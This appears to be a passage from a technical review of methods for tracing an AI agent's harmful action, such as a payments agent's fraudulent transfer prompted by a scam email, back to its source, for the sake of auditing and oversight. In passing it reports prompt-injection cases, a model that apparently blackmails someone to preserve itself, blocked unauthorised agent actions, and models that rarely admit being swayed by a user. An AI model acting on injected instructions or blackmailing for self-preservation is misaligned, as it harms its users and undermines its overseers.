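Investigators could extend the calculation to observations by switching the email between its original and neutral versions. If the neutral email with the original note held in place gives a transfer probability of 0.78, as deleting the email did, the email's Shapley value is (0.76 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.39 and the note's is (0.74 + 0) / 2 = 0.37. The email now ranks first by only 0.02, because half of the average still comes from the unrealistic case in which the original note appears without the fraudulent email. If investigators allow only the order in which the email comes before the note, the email receives all 0.76 and the note receives nothing.

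### Replacing the observation

Re-running the payments agent's decisions does not reveal that the email caused the transfer. If the agent decides again whether to write the note, the email is still in its context, so it writes the note again and makes the transfer 80% of the time. It also makes the transfer 80% of the time if it decides again at the moment of payment. Both rates are 20 points below the 100% assigned to the original run, in which the transfer happened. With enough continuations, Shah's rule selects the payment. Only replacing the email lowers the probability of the transfer to 4%.

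The problem gets worse as the email's influence gets stronger. If the email made the transfer almost certain, redrawing any later decision would give the same result, and every decision would score about zero. Mahale demonstrates this with a tool call that always copies the retrieval. Redrawing the call never changes it, so its measured effects are all exactly zero. Mahale recommends reporting how often a redraw produced a different action, because a step that never changed has not been tested. Forcing a different action at that step would test it.

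Shah's report on a customer-support agent that issued an improper refund uses re-runs from earlier steps to identify the decision to refund as the cause. It also shows the context in which the agent made that decision, including an injected instruction. A reader may well suspect the instruction, but confirming the suspicion requires another set of runs with the instruction replaced.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, with up to four searches per question. For a sample of 1,000 questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the agent from that point. They checked whether the answer got worse, the next search found less of the relevant evidence, or the agent needed more turns.

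One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, which gave the agent a name to search for next. Similarly, in 35.7% of 23,322 document observations, removing the document hurt the run even though a model given only the question and that document did no better than one given the question alone. The two measures of usefulness were almost uncorrelated (−0.026). Scoring documents in isolation would therefore have missed many that shaped the search.

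The exact share is less certain because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted any net worsening, however small, as an effect, and re-runs of an agent can differ even when nobody has deleted anything. They also measured success at answering questions, so their result does not show how often an observation leads to a harmful act.

A small number of continuations leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 10 out of 20 end badly, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 0.30 to 0.70. Narrowing it to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 380 continuations. Large effects take fewer continuations to establish. If the transfer happens in 16 of 20 continuations with the original email and 1 of 20 with the neutral one, the intervals are roughly 0.58 to 0.92 and 0.01 to 0.24, which do not overlap.

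The comparison with the original email matters because the transfer was not certain even with that email. Measured against the single original run, a change that had no effect would seem to reduce the risk by 20 points. An overseer who tests 200 harmless observations at the 95% level should also expect about ten false alarms, so any observation that stands out needs a second test with fresh runs.

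### Resampling a model's written reasoning

Agents also write reasoning between their actions, and the same approach works on individual sentences of that reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced a version for mathematical reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter model and ten difficult problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

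For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. They measured the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In the second set, the model often wrote much the same sentence again, which revealed little about whether the sentence mattered. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations from that set in which the replacement had a different meaning, according to a numerical similarity measure.

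Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, ranked calculations highest. The likely reason is that a calculation often follows from a plan, so a model that has already chosen the plan will redo the calculation if someone removes it. The payments agent's note depends on the email in the same way.

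These were math problems solved without tools, and no new observations arrived during the reasoning. Macar and colleagues later extended resampling to decisions, including a scenario in which a model acting as an agent appears to blackmail someone to preserve itself. They also measured a sentence's resilience, meaning how many times they had to remove it before its content stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether the model blackmailed someone, so a sentence that seems to state a motive may have little effect on what the model does.

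Resilience also helps trace observations. If the payments agent keeps writing its note again after investigators remove it, the source of the note is probably still in the context. The investigators can then replace earlier observations one at a time until the agent stops writing the note.

### Correcting a step and checking the outcome

Other methods replace an action with a better one. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose up to three small corrections to each step of a failed run. It counts a step as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four collections of mathematics, programming and search tasks. The rate ranged from 22% on difficult search questions to 52% on school mathematics.

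Those repairs are weaker evidence of cause than they appear. Bonagiri and colleagues executed the corrected run only for the programming tasks. For the other three collections, a language model predicted or judged the outcome. The prompt requesting the corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer in the prompt, the share of proposed corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on the difficult search questions but rose slightly on the programming tasks.

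Allowing three attempts also makes lucky successes more likely. If an unchanged re-run would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three re-runs would succeed 49% of the time. A fair comparison would re-run the agent from the same step the same number of times without the correction.

Even a correction that reliably works may not change the step that caused the error. In the payments case, phoning the supplier before the transfer would prevent the loss, but that does not make the payment step the source of the fraudulent account number. When one observation leads to harm, the agent can often prevent it at many later steps.

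In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the earliest correction that makes a failed run succeed. A language model sees the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. It corrects one step at a time, starting from the beginning, and lets the remaining steps run again. The researchers label the first step whose correction leads to success as the error. They also corrupt steps in successful runs and, if the run then fails, label the corrupted step as the cause. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

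The analyser is given the end of the run, so it could change a step that came before anything went wrong. In the payments case, it might add an early reminder to distrust changes of bank details. That would stop the transfer, but the label would go to a step before the email arrived. AgenTracer tries to limit this by instructing the analyser to make minimal corrections that fix local errors without revealing the full solution.

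Labels from corrupted runs have a different weakness, because a failure after someone corrupts a step doesn't prove that the corruption caused it. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. Their web tasks were hard, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues used their labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model to locate the error in a log without re-running anything. They tested it on Who&When, a collection of failed runs published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Without access to the correct answers, it found the labelled step in 21% of the hand-built cases and 37% of the automatically generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 19% and 39%. Both models were tested on finding an agent's mistake, not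 an outside cause such as the email.

### Hosted models do not repeat themselves exactly

Hosted models still vary between runs at a temperature of 0, although this setting in principle removes randomness by making the model always pick the most probable next token. Shah attributes the variation to small rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests, and notes that some leading models do not let users set the temperature. A model running locally, on one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, gave exactly the same output each time.

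*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how much reruns vary for agents that fix software bugs. The experiment restarted runs at 30% and 70% of their length, rebuilt the files and let the same model continue at temperature 0. One model, compressed to an 8-bit format, issued different commands from the original run in 90% to 96% of the restarts. Another, compressed by a different method, did so in about half. The rebuilt files did not cause these differences, since 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same status code as before.

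A restarted agent can issue different commands and still get the same result. None of 359 restarts with the same model changed whether the bug was fixed, but this is weak evidence because the agents fixed at most 3% of the bugs to begin with. *Repair or Resample?* studied 536 failures and found that running the whole task again reproduced the failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure and continuing from there raised the reproduction rate to 81%. The increase was larger when there were more recorded steps to reuse, which is encouraging for long trajectories.

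The same research by Luan and colleagues also shows that a re-run can produce the accepted answer without repairing the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. Neither the original agents nor the agents in the re-run obtained the weather data. The re-run agents still gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns.

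### Tools have side effects and the world changes

A re-run of the payments agent could send real money. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by using simulated tools, and leave real tools with side effects out of scope. For software tasks, investigators can rebuild the files in an isolated container, as Gonuguntla did. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's changes to a controlled environment and can restore both the environment and the agent's context to an earlier checkpoint. Neither approach can recall an email or reverse a bank transfer. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that hidden state and irreversible operations require snapshots of the environment and random seeds, which a text log does not contain.

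Outside services can also respond differently during a replay. In one replay in the study by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's interface returned an error for too many requests, though it had worked normally in the original run. Recorded responses solve this only while the agent keeps making the same requests. If the payments agent receives a neutral email and then opens a supplier portal it had not visited before, the log contains no response for that request. Someone has to query the real portal, which may have changed since the incident, or invent an answer. The email will appear to be the sole cause if the invented page shows the genuine account, but will appear to make no difference if the page shows the fraudulent one.

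After one step is changed, the later entries in the log are rarely still valid, so reusing them is unreliable. When Gonuguntla switched to a different model 30% of the way through a run, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still matched what the new model did.

Re-running the agent with a different model creates a similar problem, but investigators may have no choice if the provider has withdrawn the original model. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) tested whether a substitute could choose the best correction for an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model. In a simulated household environment, choices based on twenty continuations per correction by a 14-billion-parameter model were about as good as choices based on one continuation by the agent itself. A stronger model may avoid a mistake that an observation led the original model to make, in which case an investigator who relies on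 the stronger model would underestimate that observation's influence.

### A good outcome can hide a changed decision

If an agent recovers after a bad decision, a score based only on the final outcome misses the change. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, had models make individual sensitive tool calls again from the same history. They executed the new call, replayed the original later calls and checked whether the task still succeeded. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task succeeded even though the new call or its immediate effect differed from the original. In 22 of those 23, the model still used the intended tool, so comparing only tool names would also have missed the difference.

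Agents that continue freely can also correct course. In a separate experiment by Ahad and colleagues, a security filter blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to complete the action the user had authorised. In a re-run, the payments agent could likewise send money to the fraudster, notice the mistake and get the payment cancelled. Counting that run as harmless would make the email appear less influential than it was, so investigators need to record whether the agent attempted the transfer as well as where the money ended up.

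## Do gradients, attention or activations reveal the source?

Deleting text and re-running an agent both involve only changing the model's inputs and recording its outputs. Investigators who have the model's weights can also examine the calculations in between. A single calculation can score every token in the record, whereas leave-one-out removal needs a separate pass for each component. How useful such a score is for identifying causes depends on what it measures.

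### Gradient saliency

A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient saliency measures how fast the action's score would change if someone nudged those numbers slightly. Investigators run the model once over the record and the action, then work backwards through the same calculation to get the derivative for every number in every embedding. The saliency of token i is the size of its gradient, often the sum of the absolute values:

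a_i = ‖∂S / ∂e_i‖₁

Here S is the action's score, usually its log-probability, and e_i is the token's embedding.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but deleting an email is a large change. If the investigators of the payments agent could fade out the email or the note gradually, and the probability of the transfer changed linearly, the slope at the full record would be 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for the email and 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 for the note. These are exactly the leave-one-out effects, so the gradient would miss the email for the same reason they do. Real models do not respond linearly, so the gradient may be larger or smaller than the effect of deletion.

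Taking absolute values also discards the direction of influence. A message warning the agent about changed bank details could score as high as the fraudulent email, even though the warning made the transfer less likely.

### Attention weights

Attention moves information between tokens inside the model. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across that token and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. The simplest attribution score for an email is the average attention weight from the action's tokens to the email's tokens.

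An attention weight measures how much a head drew from a position, but later layers may ignore that information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, cite earlier research in which people could often change attention weights without changing the output much. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found the weights concentrated on a few tokens such as full stops, and suspect that the model uses these to collect information about the whole sentence. In the payments record, the model's internal signals at the note's position may already contain information from the email, so a high weight on the note does not show which of the two was the source.

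Some heads are more informative than others. In one example from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, a model reads a football report and states the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head puts high weight on the three field-goal distances, while two others favour apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

score(source) = Σ_h θ_h × A_h(source)

A_h is the attention from head h to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_h is the learned weight for that head. To learn these weights, the researchers made 32 random sets of deletions in each of 2,000 examples and fitted the scores to predict how the probability of the response changed. AT2 can then score new text without any deletions.

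AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new example, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. This held for questions about documents, for summaries, and for a reasoning model's own written thoughts. AT2 also worked about as well when trained on general instructions rather than on the task at hand. But because it learns from deletions, even a perfect AT2 score would only predict the effects of deletions. ContextCite, which measures those effects directly, ranked the payments agent's note above the email that produced it.

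AttnTrace addresses the problem of duplicate texts. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so texts that match equally well must split the weight. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the weight any one token can get when several tokens have similar internal representations. If m tokens have identical representations, none can get more than 1/m. AttnTrace therefore scores random subsets of the passages, which contain fewer duplicates, and averages the results. Within each passage, it averages only the highest token weights so that uninformative tokens don't dilute the score.

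AttnTrace was tested on a question-answering collection in which an attacker had planted five false texts for each question. On average, 95% of the five passages it selected were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, which relies on deleting text. As in the ContextCite tests, the model received all the texts together, so the result does not show whether attention can trace a note back to an email.

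### One action, several questions

The methods so far treat an action as having a single list of causes, but different features of one action can come from different parts of the record. Liu and colleagues therefore give their method a question along with the record and the action. They use four types of question, each paired with an alternative action that lacks the feature the question is about. The last column applies them to the payments agent.

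| What the auditor asks | Alternative action | Source in the payments run |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this value come from? | Act without committing to the value | The email with the new account |
| Which policy governed the action? | Wait, and keep meeting the policy's conditions | The rule on when to pay invoices |
| How did an earlier failure lead to this? | Take a corrected action that avoids the failure | The decision to record the account unchecked |
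| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | Avoid the action and follow the safety rules | The email |

The payment rule and the origin of the account number are correct answers to different questions, so an attribution method that returns the rule has failed only if the auditor wanted to know where the account number came from.

Liu and colleagues designed the method for cases in which auditors cannot access the acting model's weights. They use a proxy model, a small open model that reads the record afterwards. The method has five steps:

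1. Write the alternative action from a template.
2. Show the proxy the record and ask which action the assistant should take next, with the real action and the alternative labelled A and B. Subtract the proxy's raw score for the alternative's letter from its score for the real action's letter. Swap the letters, repeat, and average the two differences to get J. Averaging reduces the effect of any preference for one letter.
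3. Take the gradient of J with respect to every token in the record. The size of each token's gradient is a_i.
4. Reweight each token by its relevance to the question: w_i = a_i × exp(R_i / τ). R_i measures how similar the token's embedding is to the average embedding of the question's informative words, and τ is an adjustable setting.
5. Add up the token weights in each step of the record, divide by the square root of the number of tokens, and rank the steps.

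Because of the comparison in step 2, an unpaid invoice should have little effect on J, although it would have a large effect on the probability of the transfer. The invoice supports paying someone, but it gives little reason to prefer the fraudster's account over an action that leaves the choice of account open.

The reweighting starts from the gradient and shifts it towards words related to the question. A token with a similarity of 0.3 gets about 7.4 times the boost of a token with a similarity of 0.1 when τ = 0.1, but only about 1.2 times the boost when τ = 1. Liu and colleagues chose 0.1 for two of their proxies and 1 for the third. The square root in step 5 is a compromise between a plain sum, which would favour long steps, and a plain average, which would penalise long steps that contain a few important words.

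The full system runs three proxies, each with two to three billion parameters. If all three rank the same step first, the system accepts it as the source. Otherwise, a slightly larger model reads the record and picks the source from the steps that any proxy ranked in its top three. The system then combines the three rankings to select up to four later steps that carried the information forward. The resulting list can include the agent's note as well as the email, which makes it useful to an auditor.

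To check whether the question changes the ranking, Liu and colleagues swapped the question in 40 trajectories while keeping the record and action fixed. They scored each ranking by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct step comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The average was 0.67 with the original question and 0.51 with a vague question that only asked for the source. With a different type of question, the average fell to 0.36 when scored against the original answer, but the same rankings averaged 0.70 when scored against the correct answer to the new question. Questions about two different values in the same action showed a similar pattern at lower scores.

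The method has trouble distinguishing where a value first appeared from where the agent reused it. In one case, a customer asks an agent to find a new address in past orders. A tool result at step 12 contains the ZIP code 77242. The agent uses it to update an order at step 17, then changes the customer's account. The method names step 17 as the source of the ZIP code instead of step 12. When it named the wrong source for a value, it had picked a later mention 73% of the time. Neither the gradient nor the relevance score reflects when a piece of information first appeared. In the payments case, the same error would lead auditors to the note.

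### What a proxy can know about another model's action

The proxy does not have to be a model that would have taken the same action. Liu and colleagues compared several proxies with the 9-billion-parameter model that produced the trajectories. Some proxies ranked the sources of the recorded action better than that model did, even though they chose the action less often.

The correct answers come from annotations that GPT-5.6 drafted from the visible record and people reviewed. If a ZIP code first appears in a tool result, any competent reader can find it there, whichever model later used it. A proxy can therefore find the basis for an action in the record, but it cannot establish that the acting model relied on it. If two messages gave the same fraudulent account number and the agent acted on only one, the proxy would have no direct evidence of which. If training had made the acting model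 tend to pay new accounts whatever its inputs, the proxy would still rank some input first.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish their traces from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation. Investigators can treat the top-ranked steps as candidates, then replace each one and re-run the acting model.

### Reading the activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, and several tools convert them into a readable form. If such a tool showed that the email had prompted the payments agent's transfer, investigators could skip most of the experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether these tools help predict what changes a model's behaviour.

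A system called CHIVE finds unexpected model behaviours and measures what causes them. It draws 30 responses from a model for each prompt, and a second model flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, draws 30 new responses for each edit, and records how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced that to 1 in 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

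Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had shifted it by at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also query one of three tools:

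- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor given only the transcript scored 0.814. Adding the tools gave scores of 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812, so none of the tools helped. They also didn't help with a second target model or with predictors from OpenAI and Google. With the natural-language autoencoder, the Google predictor's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

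The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals video streamers set, and Gemma used a tool to look up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma's activations represented famous streamers. Adding these descriptions to the transcript lowered the predictor's estimate of the chance that the setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

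These tools did better in earlier tests, where they helped an investigator find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model, such as keeping a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. Nothing stands out when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, and a fraudulent email in the agent's context is much closer to that situation.

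In a post, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The tools may also detect what a model represents, such as that it is concealing something, even if they cannot identify what caused an action. For now, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive. Most of the transcripts came from ordinary chats of at most 8,000 characters, so the experiment does not show how the tools would perform on an agent's record of hundreds of steps.

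### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. After training on tens of thousands of such questions, two models improved substantially on new ones. Their scores came within 0.03 of those Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same transcripts.

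The training also helped on a different kind of test, in which the prompt contains a hint about the answer, such as the user's opinion. The models became better at telling whether the hint had changed their answer, but they could still be badly calibrated. When a user's opinion had changed the larger model's answer, the model acknowledged this only 11% of the time, up from zero before training.

The improvement probably did not come from introspection, because a second model trained on data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. Free-form explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger models because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. An overseer could ask a trained payments agent whether it would have made the transfer without the email,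 but the answer would be an informed guess, and a separate model trained on the same data might guess just as well.

### Changing activations during an agent run

Information can be readable in a model's activations without controlling what the model does. *Represented but Not Used* tested three models on a simple navigation task. In 34% to 58% of all situations tested, depending on the model, the agent chose a worse move even though the best one could be read from its activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) predicted from activations how decisively an agent would act. But editing the activations in the same place produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than an edit in a random direction.

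Activation patching copies internal signals from one run into another to test directly whether they control the model's behavior. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in whether the request called for a tool. Copying one activation at the last position of the prompt restored the tool call every time. This shows where in the model the decision has formed, but not which earlier text it came from. Testing whether an email caused the decision requires two prompts that differ only in the email. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on which prompts researchers choose, how finely they divide the model, and how they measure the outcome. Testing every component takes a separate pass for each one, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how gradients can approximate the effects and produce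 a shortlist for exact tests.

Circuit tracing is meant to give a fuller account by building a graph for a single prompt, leading from the input tokens through interpretable features to the candidates for the next token (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026). The graph describes a replacement model that approximates the original. People usually have to group the features by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping and applied it to 1,000 completions of Wikipedia text. These were single completions, whereas tracing the transfer back through the note would require separate graphs for the tokens of the transfer and those of the note.

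Researchers have applied patching to short agent runs. The experiments in *Computation, Not Memory* used file-management tasks of eight turns. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent on live websites with at most ten interactions per task. Runs in both studies were far shorter than those with hundreds of steps.

Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that had to choose from a list of available actions but invented an unlisted one in about a third of its 2,071 choices. They disrupted the activations for different parts of the prompt and then restored them piece by piece. Restoring a single activation raised the probability of the original choice by up to 36 percentage points when they had disrupted the action list, but by less than 2 points when they had disrupted the task description. The list clearly influenced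 the agent's choices, but the test did not show which of its properties led the agent to invent an action.

The researchers also found the duplicate problem inside the model. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the run. In those steps, disrupting the action list did not change its choice, because it recovered the value from its own history. The payments agent could likewise recover the account number from its note.

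Patching also needs two runs that match except for one controlled difference, and an agent's runs soon stop matching. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the chosen action from the list to create a matched failure, the agent invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged after one step. The payments case has the same problem. If investigators keep the note in both versions, copying every activation from a neutral email can lower the probability of the transfer by only about 0.02, the email's direct effect. If they let the agent continue from the neutral email, it never writes the note, so the second run has no activations at the note's position to copy.

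## Can reinforcement-learning credit assignment find the observation?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with numerical rewards, which often arrive long after the decisions that earned them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the resulting problem in 1961. A success may follow many decisions, and we can't tell from the success alone which of them mattered. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as learning an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. A long delay also makes the payments agent's transfer hard to trace. But the investigators are tracing an action back to an observation, rather than a reward back to an action as credit-assignment methods do.

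### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Three further quantities describe how much return to expect:

- The value V(h) is the average return from a history h onwards, if the agent continues in its usual way.
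- The action value Q(h, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a first and then continues in its usual way.
- The advantage A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h) is how much better that action is than the agent's average choice.

Many papers write these as functions of the environment's state instead of the agent's history.

The simplest credit rule gives each action all the reward that comes after it. A standard test called Key-to-Door shows why this works badly. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing. In the second, it can collect ten apples for immediate rewards. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1, but only if it has the key. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which each apple is worth either 1 or 10 for the whole run. An agent that collects them all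 gets 10 or 100, while the key adds only 1. If the two apple values are equally likely, it takes about 16,000 runs with the key and as many without it for the difference of 1 to reach twice its standard error.

Temporal-difference learning, the most common alternative, updates the value of each step from the estimated value of the next, so information about a reward spreads backwards gradually. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the delay. Some versions also give more credit to steps closer to the reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) calls this a heuristic, since a recent step is not necessarily relevant. In the payments case, these versions would give more credit to the last messages before the transfer than to the email.

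### Sending credit straight to an earlier step

RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final return at every step of a run. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

c_t = g(first t steps) − g(first t − 1 steps)

Suppose the agent picks up the key in half of its runs and always opens the door when it has the key. The predicted reward from the door rises from 0.5 to 1 when the agent picks up the key, so that step gets a credit of 0.5. Opening the door gets no credit, because the network had already predicted the reward. The credits add up to the last prediction minus the first.

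A network that sees the whole run could predict the return from the final state alone, because that state shows whether the agent has the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. Later states contain the results of earlier actions, so the actions that caused the reward get no credit. Similarly, a network could predict the payments agent's behavior from its note and give the email no credit. RUDDER counters this by predicting the return at every step and by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps. Its network also has a memory, because a network that estimates the return from scratch at each step makes new errors each time, and these can be mistaken for contributions to the return.

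Adding RUDDER to a standard training method sped up learning in 32 of 52 Atari games and raised final scores in 29. Two equally good methods could easily produce a split of 29 to 23, but RUDDER's improvement was clearest in games with long delays. In Bowling, where the score came only at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) introduces Temporal Value Transport, for agents that store past moments in a memory and look them up later. If the agent at step t reads strongly from its memory of step k, the method adds the value predicted at step t to the reward at step k. In simplified form,

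r̃_k = r_k + αV_t

where α sets the size of the addition. If the agent recalls the key as it reaches the door, the step at which it picked up the key gets a reward. The method thus credits the past moment that the agent consulted, which is close to what an investigator wants to know. But a strong memory read does not show that the agent used the information, just as a high attention weight does not.

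Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, learn which earlier states predict a later reward. They fit the formula

r_t ≈ g(s_t) Σ_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)

where b(s_t) is the reward that the current state predicts by itself, c(s_k) is the contribution of an earlier state, and g(s_t), between 0 and 1, determines whether past contributions matter now. The fitted c(s) is the credit, which they call a synthetic return.

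Raposo and colleagues also examined which states received credit. In one task, an agent moved along a chain of 17 positions for ten steps. It later received a reward only if it had visited one particular position, which an agent moving at random would reach in 0.8% of runs. After training, the credit spiked at that position and was close to zero elsewhere. In a ball-catching game with all rewards withheld until the end, it spiked at each successful catch. The researchers knew what earned the reward in both tasks, so they could test whether the credit was correct. Neither task shows whether a state that predicts a reward without helping to produce it would also receive credit, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

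### Comparing probabilities before and after the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues work backwards from the outcome. Their hindsight distribution h(a | x, y) is the probability that the agent took action a in situation x, given that outcome y followed. They divide it by π(a | x), the action's probability before anyone knew the outcome:

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y | x, a) / P(y | x)

The equality is Bayes' rule. The ratio is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely, and 1 if it made no difference.

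In one version of the payments case, the agent makes only one uncertain decision after reading the email. In 20% of runs it phones the supplier, learns of the fraud and does not pay. In the other 80% it records the new account and always pays. Recording the account therefore has a probability of 0.80 beforehand and 1 among the runs that end in the transfer. The ratio is 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, and the advantage is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The email gets no credit, as with redrawing the agent's decisions, because it is part of the situation x in which the agent decides.

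Mesnard and colleagues give an example about football. Alice plays badly, but her new teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and they win. Before the game, Alice had no reason to expect more than an even chance, so a standard method treats the win as better than expected and reinforces her mistakes. Mesnard and colleagues instead include Megan's skill when they calculate what to expect:

Credit for A_t = G_t − V(X_t, Φ_t)

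X_t is what the agent knew when it acted, and Φ_t is information that became available later. If Φ_t includes Megan's skill, the expected result is close to a win, so Alice's actions get almost no credit for the win.

Φ_t must not contain information about the action, or it could predict the result so well that no action would ever get credit. The researchers train a second network to guess the action from Φ_t, and they add a penalty when it guesses better than it could from the agent's ordinary behaviour alone. In the version of Key-to-Door with variable apples, their method learned to open the door quickly and consistently, whereas a standard method needed about three billion steps to open it 80% of the time. On a simpler task with very little randomness, their method did slightly worse than the standard one because some information about the action leaked into Φ_t.

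### The part of the outcome that training discards

In the payments case, the fraudulent email plays Megan's role. The agent did not influence its contents, so for any action before the email arrived, such as opening the inbox, the email belongs in Φ_t. For any later action, it is already part of X_t. In both cases, the method subtracts the email's influence before it assigns credit. This makes sense in training, because an agent cannot learn to receive better emails, but the investigators want to measure that influence.

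Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, keep both parts. They treat the environment as a second player that chooses what happens after each of the agent's actions, and they split the return into a starting value, the agent's contributions and the environment's:

G = V(s₀) + Σ_t γᵗ [ A(s_t, a_t) + γB(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

A is the advantage, which the paper calls skill. B is luck, the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. In the paper's example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected reward, so the difference in their winnings is entirely luck. For an agent that receives a fraudulent email, the email is bad luck in this sense, so its credit appears in the B terms.

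If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, RUDDER's ideal credit for a step is the change in action value, Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). This change equals B + A because it includes both what the environment did and how the agent responded. Separating the two requires one more prediction, made after the observation arrives and before the agent responds.

### From rewards to harmful actions

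To apply this to the payments agent, let Y be 1 if the run includes the transfer and 0 if it does not, and let V(h) be the probability that Y = 1 given the history so far. When an observation o arrives after history h, its credit is the jump in that probability:

Credit of o = V(h, o) − V(h)

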